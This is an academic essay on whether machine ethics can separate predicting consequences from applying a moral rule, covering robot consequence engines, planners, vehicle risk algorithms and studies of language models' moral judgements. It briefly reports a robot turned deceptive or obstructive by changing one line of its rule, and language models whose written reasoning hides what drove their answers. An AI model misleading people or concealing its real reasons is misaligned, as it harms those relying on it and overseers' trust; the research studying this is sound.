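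Another of McDowell's arguments threatens conceptual separability. He held that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, competing considerations are *silenced* rather than outweighed. Someone who sees that a friend is in serious trouble does not weigh this against going to an enjoyable party. For such a person, seeing the situation correctly settles what to do, so no separate task of choosing an action remains.

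This claim is difficult to test, because if two people agree that a remark would be cruel but disagree about whether to make it, McDowell can say that one of them does not fully see its cruelty. But a cruel truth is sometimes necessary, and two people can understand both the word "cruel" and the listener yet disagree about whether this is such a time. It is natural to say that they disagree about what to do. If so, estimating consequences with thick concepts requires moral judgement but does not settle which action is right, so the two tasks remain distinct.

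### Rewriting every theory as a sum of value

Some philosophers have suggested that nearly any moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. James Dreier set out a version of this idea in 1993. To *consequentialize* a theory, one includes the act itself, with its history and motive, in the outcome, and then ranks outcomes so that the acts the theory permits always come out best. A duty not to lie becomes a large negative value for outcomes in which one lies. If this works, every machine could predict outcomes, add up their value and choose the highest total, as the Andersons described.

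Some duties require values that differ from agent to agent. Suppose a theory forbids me to kill one person even to stop others from committing five murders. If every killing has a value of −1, killing the one is better, because the total is −1 instead of −5. To get the right verdict, my ranking has to treat my own killing as worse than theirs, say −10. Another agent's ranking must give the −10 to that agent's killings instead. The estimator therefore has to record who does what, and no single ranking will work for all agents. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that allowing rankings to vary in this way stretches the idea of consequentialism too far, and that if consequentialism means ranking outcomes in the same way for all agents, some theories cannot be restated in its terms.

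Even where the restatement succeeds, the information that the rule requires does not change. It only becomes part of the outcome.

| Theory | What the outcome must include | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to the worst off | How well off people are overall | The utilitarian's own sources, asked for totals as well as changes |
| Ross's duties | Promises, past wrongs and favours; harms separately from benefits | Records, the people involved, expert scoring |
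| Kant's universal law | The maxim, and what would follow if everyone adopted it | The agent; a model of society |
| Double effect | Whether each harm is a means; what the agent intends | A causal model; the agent's plan |
| Virtue ethics and particularism | Whatever a perceptive person would notice | People with the relevant moral concepts |

A designer can put the value function in either the estimator or the chooser. If it is in the estimator, the choice rule becomes trivial, but producing the estimates requires a complete moral theory. If it is in the chooser, the estimator has to provide descriptions detailed enough to apply that theory. Gips and the Andersons had the same choice about where to measure pleasure, and consequentializing does not determine which option is better.

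Consequentializing a theory can also reverse the order of the work. One could consequentialize MedEthEx by giving a value of 1 to the right act in each of the 18 cases and 0 to the wrong one. A machine that maximised this value would follow the learned principle exactly. But somebody would have to know the right act in each case before assigning the values, and the values wouldn't determine the right act in a new case.

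A moral theory can also leave open how to act under uncertainty. Suppose a theory forbids breaking promises, and a designer represents this as a penalty of 1,000, which is more than any benefit the machine will ever have to weigh against it. The machine will then keep its promises whenever it is certain what will happen, and it would make the same choices with a penalty of 10,000. Now suppose an act worth 2 carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of breaking a promise. With the smaller penalty, the expected penalty is 1 and the machine acts, but with the larger one it is 10 and the machine does not. The original duty does not determine which penalty is right, so somebody has to decide how much risk of breaking a promise is acceptable before an estimate of 0.001 is of any use.

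## Machines built with a separate predictor and a separate ethical rule

Several research groups have built machines as the Andersons described, with one component that predicts each act's consequences and another that applies an ethical rule to the predictions. By 2020, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* had identified 48 ethical machines, including both working programs and designs detailed enough to build.

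Machines with this structure allow two tests of whether the tasks are separable in practice. In a *swap test*, a designer replaces the ethical rule, leaves the predictor alone, and checks whether the machine now acts as the new rule requires. In a *fault-tracing test*, someone starts from a bad act and tries to work out which part caused it. If the parts are separable, swaps should work, and it should be possible to trace most faults to a single part.

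### A robot that simulates its options

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a *consequence engine*, which simulates each act the robot could take next. In their main example, a person is walking towards a hole she has not seen, and the robot has four possible acts. For each act, an evaluator scores the simulated danger to the robot and to the person as 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision, or 10 for a fall into the hole.

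| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the act least dangerous for her. Here it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

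This rule uses only the order of the person's scores, so the robot would do the same if a collision scored 9. A rule that minimised the total danger would also choose to bump into her, because the total is 8 for bumping and 10 for standing still or turning left. But if a collision scored 6, the total for bumping would be 12, and the robot would stand still or turn left under this second rule. A designer who replaced the first rule with the second might therefore need more precise scores.

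In the laboratory, a robot called A had to reach a goal on the far side of a virtual hole. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way. Overhead cameras supplied the robots' positions and headings, and the programmers had entered the hole in the simulator beforehand. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 10 seconds of each of about 30 possible acts.

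Alone in the arena, A always avoided the hole. With H present, A intercepted and saved it in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. Winfield and colleagues then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved at least one robot about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In the other 42% it saved neither, often because it hesitated between them until it was too late. Most of its successes were due to noise, since small differences in timing sometimes made the engine detect one robot's danger first. In his own account of the work, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014), Winfield calls the robot's behaviour dithering and says he does not claim it is ethical in any formal sense.

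The dithering is hard to attribute to either part. The predictor correctly detected that both robots were in danger, and the rule gave no reason to favour either. But each simulation assumed that A would continue an act for 10 seconds, while A chose again every half second and the controller kept no record of A's earlier acts. The forecast that heading for H would save H was therefore true only if A kept going. A designer could fix this in the rule, by making A finish any rescue it starts, or in the predictor, by simulating A's later choices. The second repair would require including the rule in the predictor, as in the earlier example of Ann's two injections.

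The working robot also did not fully separate prediction from the ethical rule. It scored each possible destination by its closeness to the goal, and when another robot was in danger, it added a stronger term for moving towards that robot. Being near somebody in danger helps only because H will probably swerve, so the extra term puts a prediction inside the rule. Winfield and colleagues say that the term was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster, so in this case mixing the two tasks improved the robot's performance.

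### Tracing a fault

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine for a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program rather than the limited number a laboratory can test. To keep the number of situations finite, they replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

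The first person never fell into the hole, but the second fell in with a probability of about 72%. Dennis and colleagues could trace this to the robot's first move. Neither person had moved yet, so the engine detected no danger, and the robot went to the safe corner nearest its goal. When the second person moved, the hole was between that person and the robot.

They then tested the ethical rule on its own, using made-up predictions. They invented four acts and let each have any combination of four outcomes, in which the robot or a person fell into the hole or had a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each act and 65,536 for all four together. They used the model checker to prove that the engine selected an act predicted to leave a person in the hole only when every other act was predicted to do the same. They proved similar results for the less serious outcomes.

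This is good evidence for practical separability, because it shows that the rule is not at fault, whichever predictor is connected to it. The predictor's forecasts for the first move were also correct, but they covered only one act, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't recognise when an act will leave it with only bad options later. The fault lay in what the designers had asked the predictor to predict. Testing each part against its own specification will miss this kind of fault, because both parts pass.

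Some faults also involve both the predictor and the ethical rule. Suppose a machine should refuse any act with more than a 1% risk of serious harm, but a programmer enters the limit as 3%. If an act carries a 4% risk and the predictor estimates it at 2%, the machine goes ahead, though correcting either mistake would have stopped it. If the true risk is 2% and the estimate is 0.5%, the machine also goes ahead, but stopping it would require correcting both mistakes. An investigator who replaced one part at a time would therefore blame both parts in the first case and neither in the second.

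Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use one module to rate the ethical risk in a case and a separate engine to apply if-then rules to the rating. Both use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. Dyoub and Lisi extend earlier work on checking rules by drawing a diagram of how the rules feed into one another and searching it for rules that are missing, contradictory, circular or redundant. These checks require no forecasts, but a set of rules can pass them all and still receive the wrong risk level. The design also allows rules that base a decision on the facts of the case without using the risk level, which suggests that a single rating will not always give the engine enough information.

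### Changing one line of the rule

Winfield wrote on Robohub, a robotics website, that "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical or not allowed, depending on what the consequence engine was for. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) shows how far a designer can go in changing what counts as bad.

The experiment used two humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, one of them again standing in for a person. The person had to choose between two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward and which a penalty. The assistant robot had this information and five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. Its predictor inferred which button the person was heading for and calculated where the person and the robot would end up under each option. An evaluation module then scored those final positions separately for the person and the robot, and combined the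 scores into one number.

Changing a single line in this module produced three different robots.

| Version | If the person heads for the right button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Goes to the right button and blocks the person | Goes to the right button |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

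The aggressive version reverses the sign of the helpful version's score. This is the clearest successful swap of ethical rules in the field, since the predictor did not change and each robot did what its new rule required. But the separability that makes rules easy to improve also makes them easy to corrupt. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a dishonest manufacturer or a hacker could turn a helpful machine into a harmful one by changing one line, and they doubt whether anyone should put explicit ethical rules into machines such as driverless cars.

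The swap was easy partly because all three rules needed the same facts about where the person and the robot would end up. It also depended on the predictor's assumption that the person always goes where the robot points. The robot standing in for the person did this every time. A real person would probably stop following the aggressive robot's advice after losing a few games, and the predictor would then be wrong. It could become accurate again by learning from what the person did, but the rule would already have changed the behavior it has to learn. If people know or can guess how a machine chooses, its rule affects what they do, and an accurate predictor has to account for that.

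### Separate models of the good and the right

A consequence engine suits rules about outcomes. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, another article on Robohub, Winfield says it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. In 2017 Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published a logic-programming framework that was meant to cover more of these theories. It divides the work among four models:

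1. The action model works out how a situation develops after an act.
2. The causal model determines which of the later events the act caused.
3. The model of the good says which events are good or bad.
4. The model of the right says which acts are permissible.

The last two of the four models correspond to the questions that Moore accused philosophers of confusing. A programmer can keep the first three models and change only the principle in the fourth. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) report in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that the framework included eight principles, among them act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, codes of conduct, a version of Kant's ban on using people merely as means, and double effect.

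Sarmiento and colleagues, who work on a successor to the framework, explain why it needs a causal model as well as an action model. Many programs describe the trolley problem by making the death of the person on the side track part of the act of pulling the lever. A principle that forbids intrinsically bad acts will then treat pulling the lever like shooting the person. Other programs compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, such a program attributes that death to whoever pulled the lever. Both kinds of program predict the outcome correctly but may reach the wrong verdict. The solution is to make the lever affect only the trolley's path, and then derive the deaths from that.

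Sarmiento and colleagues also describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake. A village's treatment plant can't clean the water once pollution reaches a certain threshold, and either factory's waste alone is enough to reach it. If both factories start at the same time, the village loses its water, but it would have lost it even if only one had started. Neither factory therefore counts as a cause under a test of whether the harm would have happened without it. The researchers instead use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Both factories are causes under this test. If the first factory's waste has already cut off the water before the second starts, only the first is a cause.

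A rule that assigns blame needs this information, whereas an act utilitarian who controls one factory needs only to compare what happens if the factory starts with what happens if it does not. A programmer who wants to be able to change the principle later therefore needs a causal model that returns more than a forecast.

### Changing the facts and keeping the rules

This group's newest paper, *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to lies and other statements. It reverses the swap test by holding the rules fixed and changing the facts. Its example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists (fascists) interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery.

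The program takes two lists of facts, one of what Pablo believes and one of what is true. It applies the same causal rules to both, to find what he expects each answer to cause and what it would really cause. A killing scores −4, and any other harm the Falangists inflict scores −3. The paper's rules and scores give these totals:

| Pablo's answer | What he expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
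| The family's house | −4 (they kill Ramon) | −3 (they find nobody and harm Pablo) |
| The cemetery | −3 (they find nobody and harm Pablo) | −4 (they kill Ramon) |
| Madrid, then escape if they go to check | 0 (both survive) | −3 (they do not believe him and harm him) |

If Pablo stays silent, the Falangists harm him, for a total of −3 in both columns. A rule based on expected consequences therefore selects Madrid with the escape. A rule based on actual consequences excludes only the cemetery. A strict duty of honesty forbids both lies. Two rules based on the philosopher Benjamin Constant's reply to strict honesty permit both lies. One permits them because murderers have no right to the truth, and the other because an honest answer would have worse expected consequences.

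The two columns also help trace faults. If Pablo says "the cemetery" and Ramon dies, comparing the columns shows that Pablo's false belief about where Ramon was hiding caused the mistake, because the causal rules were the same throughout.

Icard and colleagues then make two variants of the case without changing any rule. In the first, they add the fact that the Falangists would believe Ramon was in Madrid. They say that expected consequences now single out Madrid, but this was already true in the original case, because Pablo believed this fact from the start. The addition instead changes the actual consequences. Naming Madrid and escaping now scores 0 in fact as well as in expectation, so it becomes the only answer the actual-consequences rule permits.

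In the second variant, the questioner is a friend who has a private motive for killing Ramon but is not "a murderer by nature". One of Constant's rules now forbids the lie, because the friend has not lost his right to the truth, while the other still permits it. Removing the "murderer" label does not change the forecast, since the friend would still kill Ramon, and the label is there only for one rule to use. The program treats it like any other fact about the scenario, but whoever enters it must decide who deserves to hear the truth.

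The paper's claim that a new situation needs new parameters but no new rules therefore holds for these two variants, but both closely resemble the original story. One causal rule, that Pablo can escape if the Falangists go to check Madrid, would be useless in a story about a hospital. The program also assumes that each list of facts leads to exactly one outcome, so its "expected" consequences involve no probabilities.

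### Several theories and one set of probabilities

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses one model of how likely each act is to lead from one situation to another, and several moral theories can use that model at once. For each theory, a designer specifies what matters about each step, how to combine that with the probabilities, and which results are better. Each theory therefore includes its own way of handling uncertainty. For example, a utilitarian takes the expected value, while someone with an absolute ban on stealing counts any chance of stealing as a full violation.

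Their example is Hal, a man who has lost his insulin. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He could instead enter his neighbour Carla's house and take her insulin, but she may need it, and there may not be enough for him.

| Outcome | Probability if Hal waits | Probability if he takes the insulin now |
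|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Only Carla dies | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both die | 0 | 0.10 |

If each death counts −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, so a utilitarian would take it. The ban on stealing requires Hal to wait. If the designers rank one theory above the other, the planner follows the higher one. If they rank them equally, it uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure that comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Kolker and colleagues' version works like this:

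1. For each plan, imagine every way it could turn out, and try to defend the plan from that position.
2. A theory objects if some other plan could have turned out better by that theory's standards and also had the better prospects beforehand.
3. For each theory, find the probability that the plan ends in an outcome to which the theory objects. Add these probabilities up over the theories, and choose the plan with the lowest total.

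Suppose Hal considers only the two plans in the table. If he takes the insulin and both people die, there is no utilitarian objection, because waiting had worse prospects. If he waits and dies, which has a probability of 0.84, there is a utilitarian objection. Taking the insulin violates the ban on stealing whatever the outcome, so the probability of an objection to it is 1. If the theories are ranked equally, Hal should wait, because waiting is less likely to lead to an objection, although expected utility favours taking the insulin.

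With only a utilitarian theory, hypothetical retrospection and maximising expected utility always select the same plan. The plan with the highest expected utility never faces an objection, since no other plan had better prospects. Every plan with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that is worse than the best outcome of the top plan, so it always faces an objection. Hypothetical retrospection can therefore select a different plan only when it must satisfy several theories, or a theory that does not use expected values.

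This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide how many thefts are as bad as a death, but it considers only how likely objections are and ignores how much is at stake. Suppose that one theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's, and that taking the insulin now has a 0.9 probability of giving Carla a mild headache and would do nothing worse to her. The probability of an objection is then 0.9 under Carla's theory if Hal takes the insulin, and 0.84 under Hal's theory if he waits. Under the procedure, Hal should wait, accepting an 84% chance of death to spare Carla a headache. The designers could prevent this by ranking Hal's theory first, but then any benefit to him, however small, would outweigh any harm to her.

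Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version with a delivery after 200 minutes, a 0.6 chance of death every 10 minutes, a risk of arrest, and the option of leaving money for Carla. They tried seven combinations of theories and rankings, five of which differed only in the theories and their ranking. When Hal's and Carla's interests ranked equally, the planner chose to steal. It still chose to steal after they added the ban on stealing at the same rank, because waiting in this version meant almost certain death. When Carla's interests came first, Hal had to wait. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

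The planner passed this swap test, which is more demanding than the one with the two buttons because the theories combine probabilities in different ways. But one of the theories permits stealing with compensation. To apply it, the model needs to include how much money Hal leaves and how likely that amount is to cover the cost of the insulin (0.7 for a large amount and 0.1 for a small one). The two-hour version includes neither, so anyone adding this theory to it would have to extend the predictor first.

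The theories also determine which predictions the planner makes. It drops a plan if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one, so it does not have to work out every future in full. Kolker and colleagues still expect the time needed to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they recommend the method only for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

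### Sharing out risk on the road

Cars have to make such choices much faster and with less certain forecasts. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) developed an algorithm that chooses a car's path and aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. A person's risk on a given path is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them. The algorithm combines five principles: keep the overall risk low, prioritize the worst-off, treat people equally, account for responsibility, and do not exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

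These principles can conflict even when everyone accepts the estimates. In the following invented example, a car can pass close to a cyclist or move out towards oncoming traffic. Harm ranges from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death).

| Path | Person | Collision probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | Cyclist | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Pass close | Passenger | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Move out | Cyclist | 0.8% | 0.5 | 0.4% |
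| Move out | Passenger | 2% | 0.4 | 0.8% |

Passing close has the lower total risk, at 1.1% against 1.2%. Moving out lowers the highest individual risk from 1.0% to 0.8% and divides the risk more equally. If the car minimizes a weighted sum of the total risk and the highest individual risk, it should move out whenever the second weight is more than half the first. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.9% per person would rule out passing close whatever the weights.

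A designer can adjust all of these settings without changing the estimates in the table. But the principle of responsibility depends on who created the danger. The table doesn't show, for example, whether the cyclist has just ridden through a red light, so the predictor has to supply that fact about the past as well as a forecast.

The team tested the algorithm in about 2,000 simulated critical situations, on different kinds of streets in Europe, the United States and China. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), reports that cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks under a selfish algorithm than under the ethical one. The choice of principles therefore affected who bore the risk, as it should if one set of principles can be successfully swapped for another. But a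 simulation cannot show whether the estimates would be accurate on a real street. TUM (2023) said in its press release that road tests with the research vehicle EDGAR were still to come.

Faults would also be harder to trace on real roads than they were on a grid. Suppose the car estimates a 0.8% chance of hitting the cyclist, moves out, and hits him. The crash does not show that the estimate or the rule was wrong, because even if the estimate was correct, about one in 125 such manoeuvres would end in a collision. If the true probability were 1.6%, records of 100 similar manoeuvres would show one or two collisions on average instead of about one, a difference far too small to detect. Records of 10,000 would show about 160 instead of 80, and the error would be obvious. An investigator can check the rule immediately by entering the recorded estimates and seeing whether it selects the same path,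 but may need thousands of cases to tell whether the predictor was at fault.

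## Language models and the line between prediction and moral judgement

The machines in the last section stored their predictions, so after a crash an investigator can read the estimated 0.8% from the car's records and check how the rule used it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it has no separate predictor or rule to inspect. It can respond to a description of an act with "that would be wrong" without giving any figure for how likely or how bad the harm would be.

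### Verdicts straight from descriptions

The best-known early example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took an existing language model and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements that crowd workers had made about everyday situations. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations it had not seen in training, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the time.

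This kind of training compares only the model's final verdict with the crowd's. Delphi might tell the three bear cases apart because it has learned to represent what happens to the child, or only because it has learned that people tend to approve of acts described with the words "to save". Either would earn the same score. As with predictors trained on regret, the training does not penalise a wrong estimate that leads to the right answer.

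The verdicts also mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. The first is largely a forecast that somebody may get hurt, while the second is about manners. The crowd workers presumably made some forecasts before they judged, but the training data include only their conclusions. If a program like Delphi labelled leaving a dog in a parked car as fine, the verdict alone would not show whether the program had underestimated how hot the car gets or given too little weight to dogs.

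Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may state a prediction, such as "the medicine has a 70% chance of helping", separately from the verdict. The model produces each word from all the text before it, so the verdict may depend on the 70% or only on the original description. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. To find out whether the 70% affected the verdict, a researcher has to change it to 20% and see whether the verdict changes.

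### Why choices do not reveal estimates

We cannot work out a model's estimates from its choices alone, because different estimates can lead to the same choice. In the original table, act A has a probability of 0.5 of giving Ann pleasure worth 6 (an intensity of 2 for 3 days), which contributes 3 to the total. A model that put the probability at 0.75 and the value at 4 would also get 3, and so would also choose A over B. If the true figures are 0.5 and 6, this model has made one mistake in forecasting and another in evaluation, but they cancel out.

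More choices help up to a point. Offer the model a prize if A helps Ann, or the same prize with a 60% chance from a lottery. It should take the lottery if it puts A's chance at 0.5, and bet on Ann if it puts it at 0.75. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed that enough choices like these would fix a rational agent's probabilities. But the method assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not A helps Ann. Without that assumption, one can multiply the probability of each possible state s by a positive number c(s), divide all the values in that state by the same number, and leave every expected value unchanged:

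Σ p(s) × v(a, s) = Σ [p(s) × c(s)] × [v(a, s) / c(s)].

The only constraint on the numbers c(s) is that the new probabilities add up to 1. Here c is 1.5 if A would help Ann and 0.5 if it would not. The value of Ann's pleasure falls from 6 to 4, and the value of Ben's bad day becomes −0.67 if A would help her and −2 if it would not. Someone who hated to see Ben suffer for nothing might care three times as much about his day when Ann's treatment fails. That would be odd, but only an assumption about values rules it out.

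All of this supposes that the agent maximises expected value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger result for agents that may not be rational, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent's behaviour as

π = p(R),

where R is what the agent wants, p is the method, however flawed, by which it turns wants into acts, and π is what it does in every possible situation. An observer sees at most π. The same π fits a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what π does, a perfectly *anti*-rational agent that wants the opposite, and an agent with no wants at all that simply follows π. Watching the agent in more situations does not help, because all three explanations fit everything it could ever do.

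Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, even if these three seem contrived. Each takes only slightly longer to describe than π itself, so it is almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. A realistic account of a person, with separate wants and biases, is probably longer. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observing behaviour cannot supply.

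The theorem is about behaviour alone, but researchers can get other evidence about a language model. They can prompt it for forecasts with no moral question attached and check many of them against outcomes. They can also give it the correct probability and see whether its moral judgement changes, or search the network for a representation of the probability and alter it. Each method rests on an assumption, for example that the forecast a model gives when prompted is the one it uses when choosing. Together, though, the methods can make some explanations much more likely than others.

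Suppose the true probability that A helps Ann is 0.4. Act A then totals 6 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, so B is right with 1.8, but a model recommends A. The first two methods would point to these explanations:

| Model's own forecast | Verdict once told that the probability is 0.4 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Switches to B | Mistaken forecast |
| 0.4 | Stays with A | Mistaken weighing |
| 0.6 | Stays with A | Mistakes in both |
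| 0.4 | Switches to B | The first verdict did not use the stated forecast |

A study can tell a mistaken forecast from a mistaken moral weighing only if it measures the forecast or holds it constant. Recent studies of moral judgement in language models differ considerably in how far they do either.

### Blame and a scarce kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, come closest to separating moral judgement from prediction, because one of their experiments holds the forecast constant. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, two patients need the same kidney. They are alike except that patient B smoked, drank heavily or did something else that can damage the kidneys. The researchers compared the models' answers with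 those of people in an earlier study.

One set of questions asked how far B was responsible. Another described a patient B who had since stopped, and asked who should get the kidney.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the disease? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for not getting the kidney? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
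| Would deciding by B's behaviour be unfair? (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Share who would decide at random | about 29% | 82.6% |

Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to patient A. The models' judgements about who was to blame matched people's, but mostly did not affect the models' choices. If anything, extended reasoning widened this gap, raising the models' ratings of responsibility while the share of random choices rose from 81.5% to 88.0%, mainly because of two model families.

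The second description also says that B is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy as A. If everyone accepts this, the difference between people and models must come from how they weigh the facts rather than from different forecasts. But some participants may have privately expected B to start drinking again, which would have given them a consequentialist reason to choose A. Asking each participant to estimate B's chance of survival would have checked this.

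The result also does not show that either side is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether blame should affect treatment, and Hosseini and colleagues do not endorse the human pattern. The result also leaves open which rule the models follow. When both patients would benefit equally, an act utilitarian is indifferent between them and can toss a coin, as can someone who believes in equal chances. The unfairness ratings suggest that the models follow the equal-chances rule, but a small change to the case would test this more directly. Suppose A would gain ten years of life and B eleven. An act utilitarian would now choose B, a believer in equal chances would still draw lots, and someone who gave enough weight to blame would still choose A.

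The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, the reasoning included B's responsibility but gave fairness as grounds for setting it aside. The researchers interpreted this as a principled stance. The reasoning is some evidence for that, but they sorted it with a simple keyword search and did not edit it to test whether the choice depended on it. The share of random choices also fell from 83% to 64% when each question was asked in a new conversation.

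In a version about hip replacements, smoking did not cause the disease but made infection and slow healing more likely. One configuration of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had chosen at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of these trials. It may have predicted a worse recovery for the smoker, or blame may have affected its choice more because less was at stake. Expected recovery and blame are both reasons to prefer the non-smoker here, so the result does not show which one explains the choice.

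### What people should do and what they will do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) measures language models' predictions of what people do as well as their moral judgements. Its scenarios describe someone who witnesses a crime, and they vary the seriousness of the crime over four levels and the witness's relationship to the culprit over another four, from stranger to family member. Six models answered three questions about every scenario, each in a separate prompt: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The researchers ran each of the 1,296 prompts three times.

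The models nearly always said that reporting the culprit was right, and on average they chose to report more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. In one case, where a best friend breaks into a house to steal valuables, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

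The paper calls this an inconsistency, but I don't think it is one. A person can expect most people to protect a friend and still think they shouldn't. If anything, the result is slight evidence that the two tasks are conceptually separable, since the same model gave different answers to a factual question and a moral one about the same scene.

A consequentialist, though, needs a forecast of what this report would bring about. What most witnesses do has little bearing on that, except that the report matters less if somebody else will call the police anyway. The models were not asked how likely the friend was to go to prison, burgle another house or take revenge. A model may favour reporting because it predicts that this would prevent more burglaries, or because it applies a rule against shielding criminals. To tell which, researchers could state these probabilities in the scenario and vary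 them. If the model still recommended reporting when doing so was certain to prevent nothing and ruin the friend's life, the verdict would not come from its forecasts.

It is also hard to say how good the models' forecasts were. Four annotators checked 80 of the scenarios, but they judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, a question the study was meant to separate from what people do.

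### Grading the reasoning

Unlike both of those studies, which start from answers, *MoReBench* (2025) starts from the reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well a response reasons about them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and another language model checks which criteria a response meets. The criteria do not favour one conclusion over another. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas, the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

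The researchers graded the written reasoning of 14 models from 2025. In the paper's table, the models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about "logical process", which means explaining how different moral considerations bear on one another. (The text gives lower averages, of 77.5% and 41.5%.) The "logical process" category mixes errors in weighing considerations with errors in predicting consequences, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model weighs badly. The paper's example of a failure is a missed prediction about an AI chess tutor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not notice that students who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and then play worse in tournaments.

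A smaller set of 150 cases requires models to reason within a particular moral theory, so it resembles the swap test from the last section. The models scored 65.9% for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for act utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics. These scores do not show whether the models' factual estimates changed with the theory. Researchers could easily check this by asking for the probability of each outcome under every theory. If a model put the chance of harm at 30% when told to reason as a utilitarian and at 60% when told to reason as a Kantian, its estimates would depend on its choice rule.

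In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue against the pessimistic reading of these scores. They point out that the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves many points out. When they asked models to write criteria too, three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' criteria. They also found that 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria they examined were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

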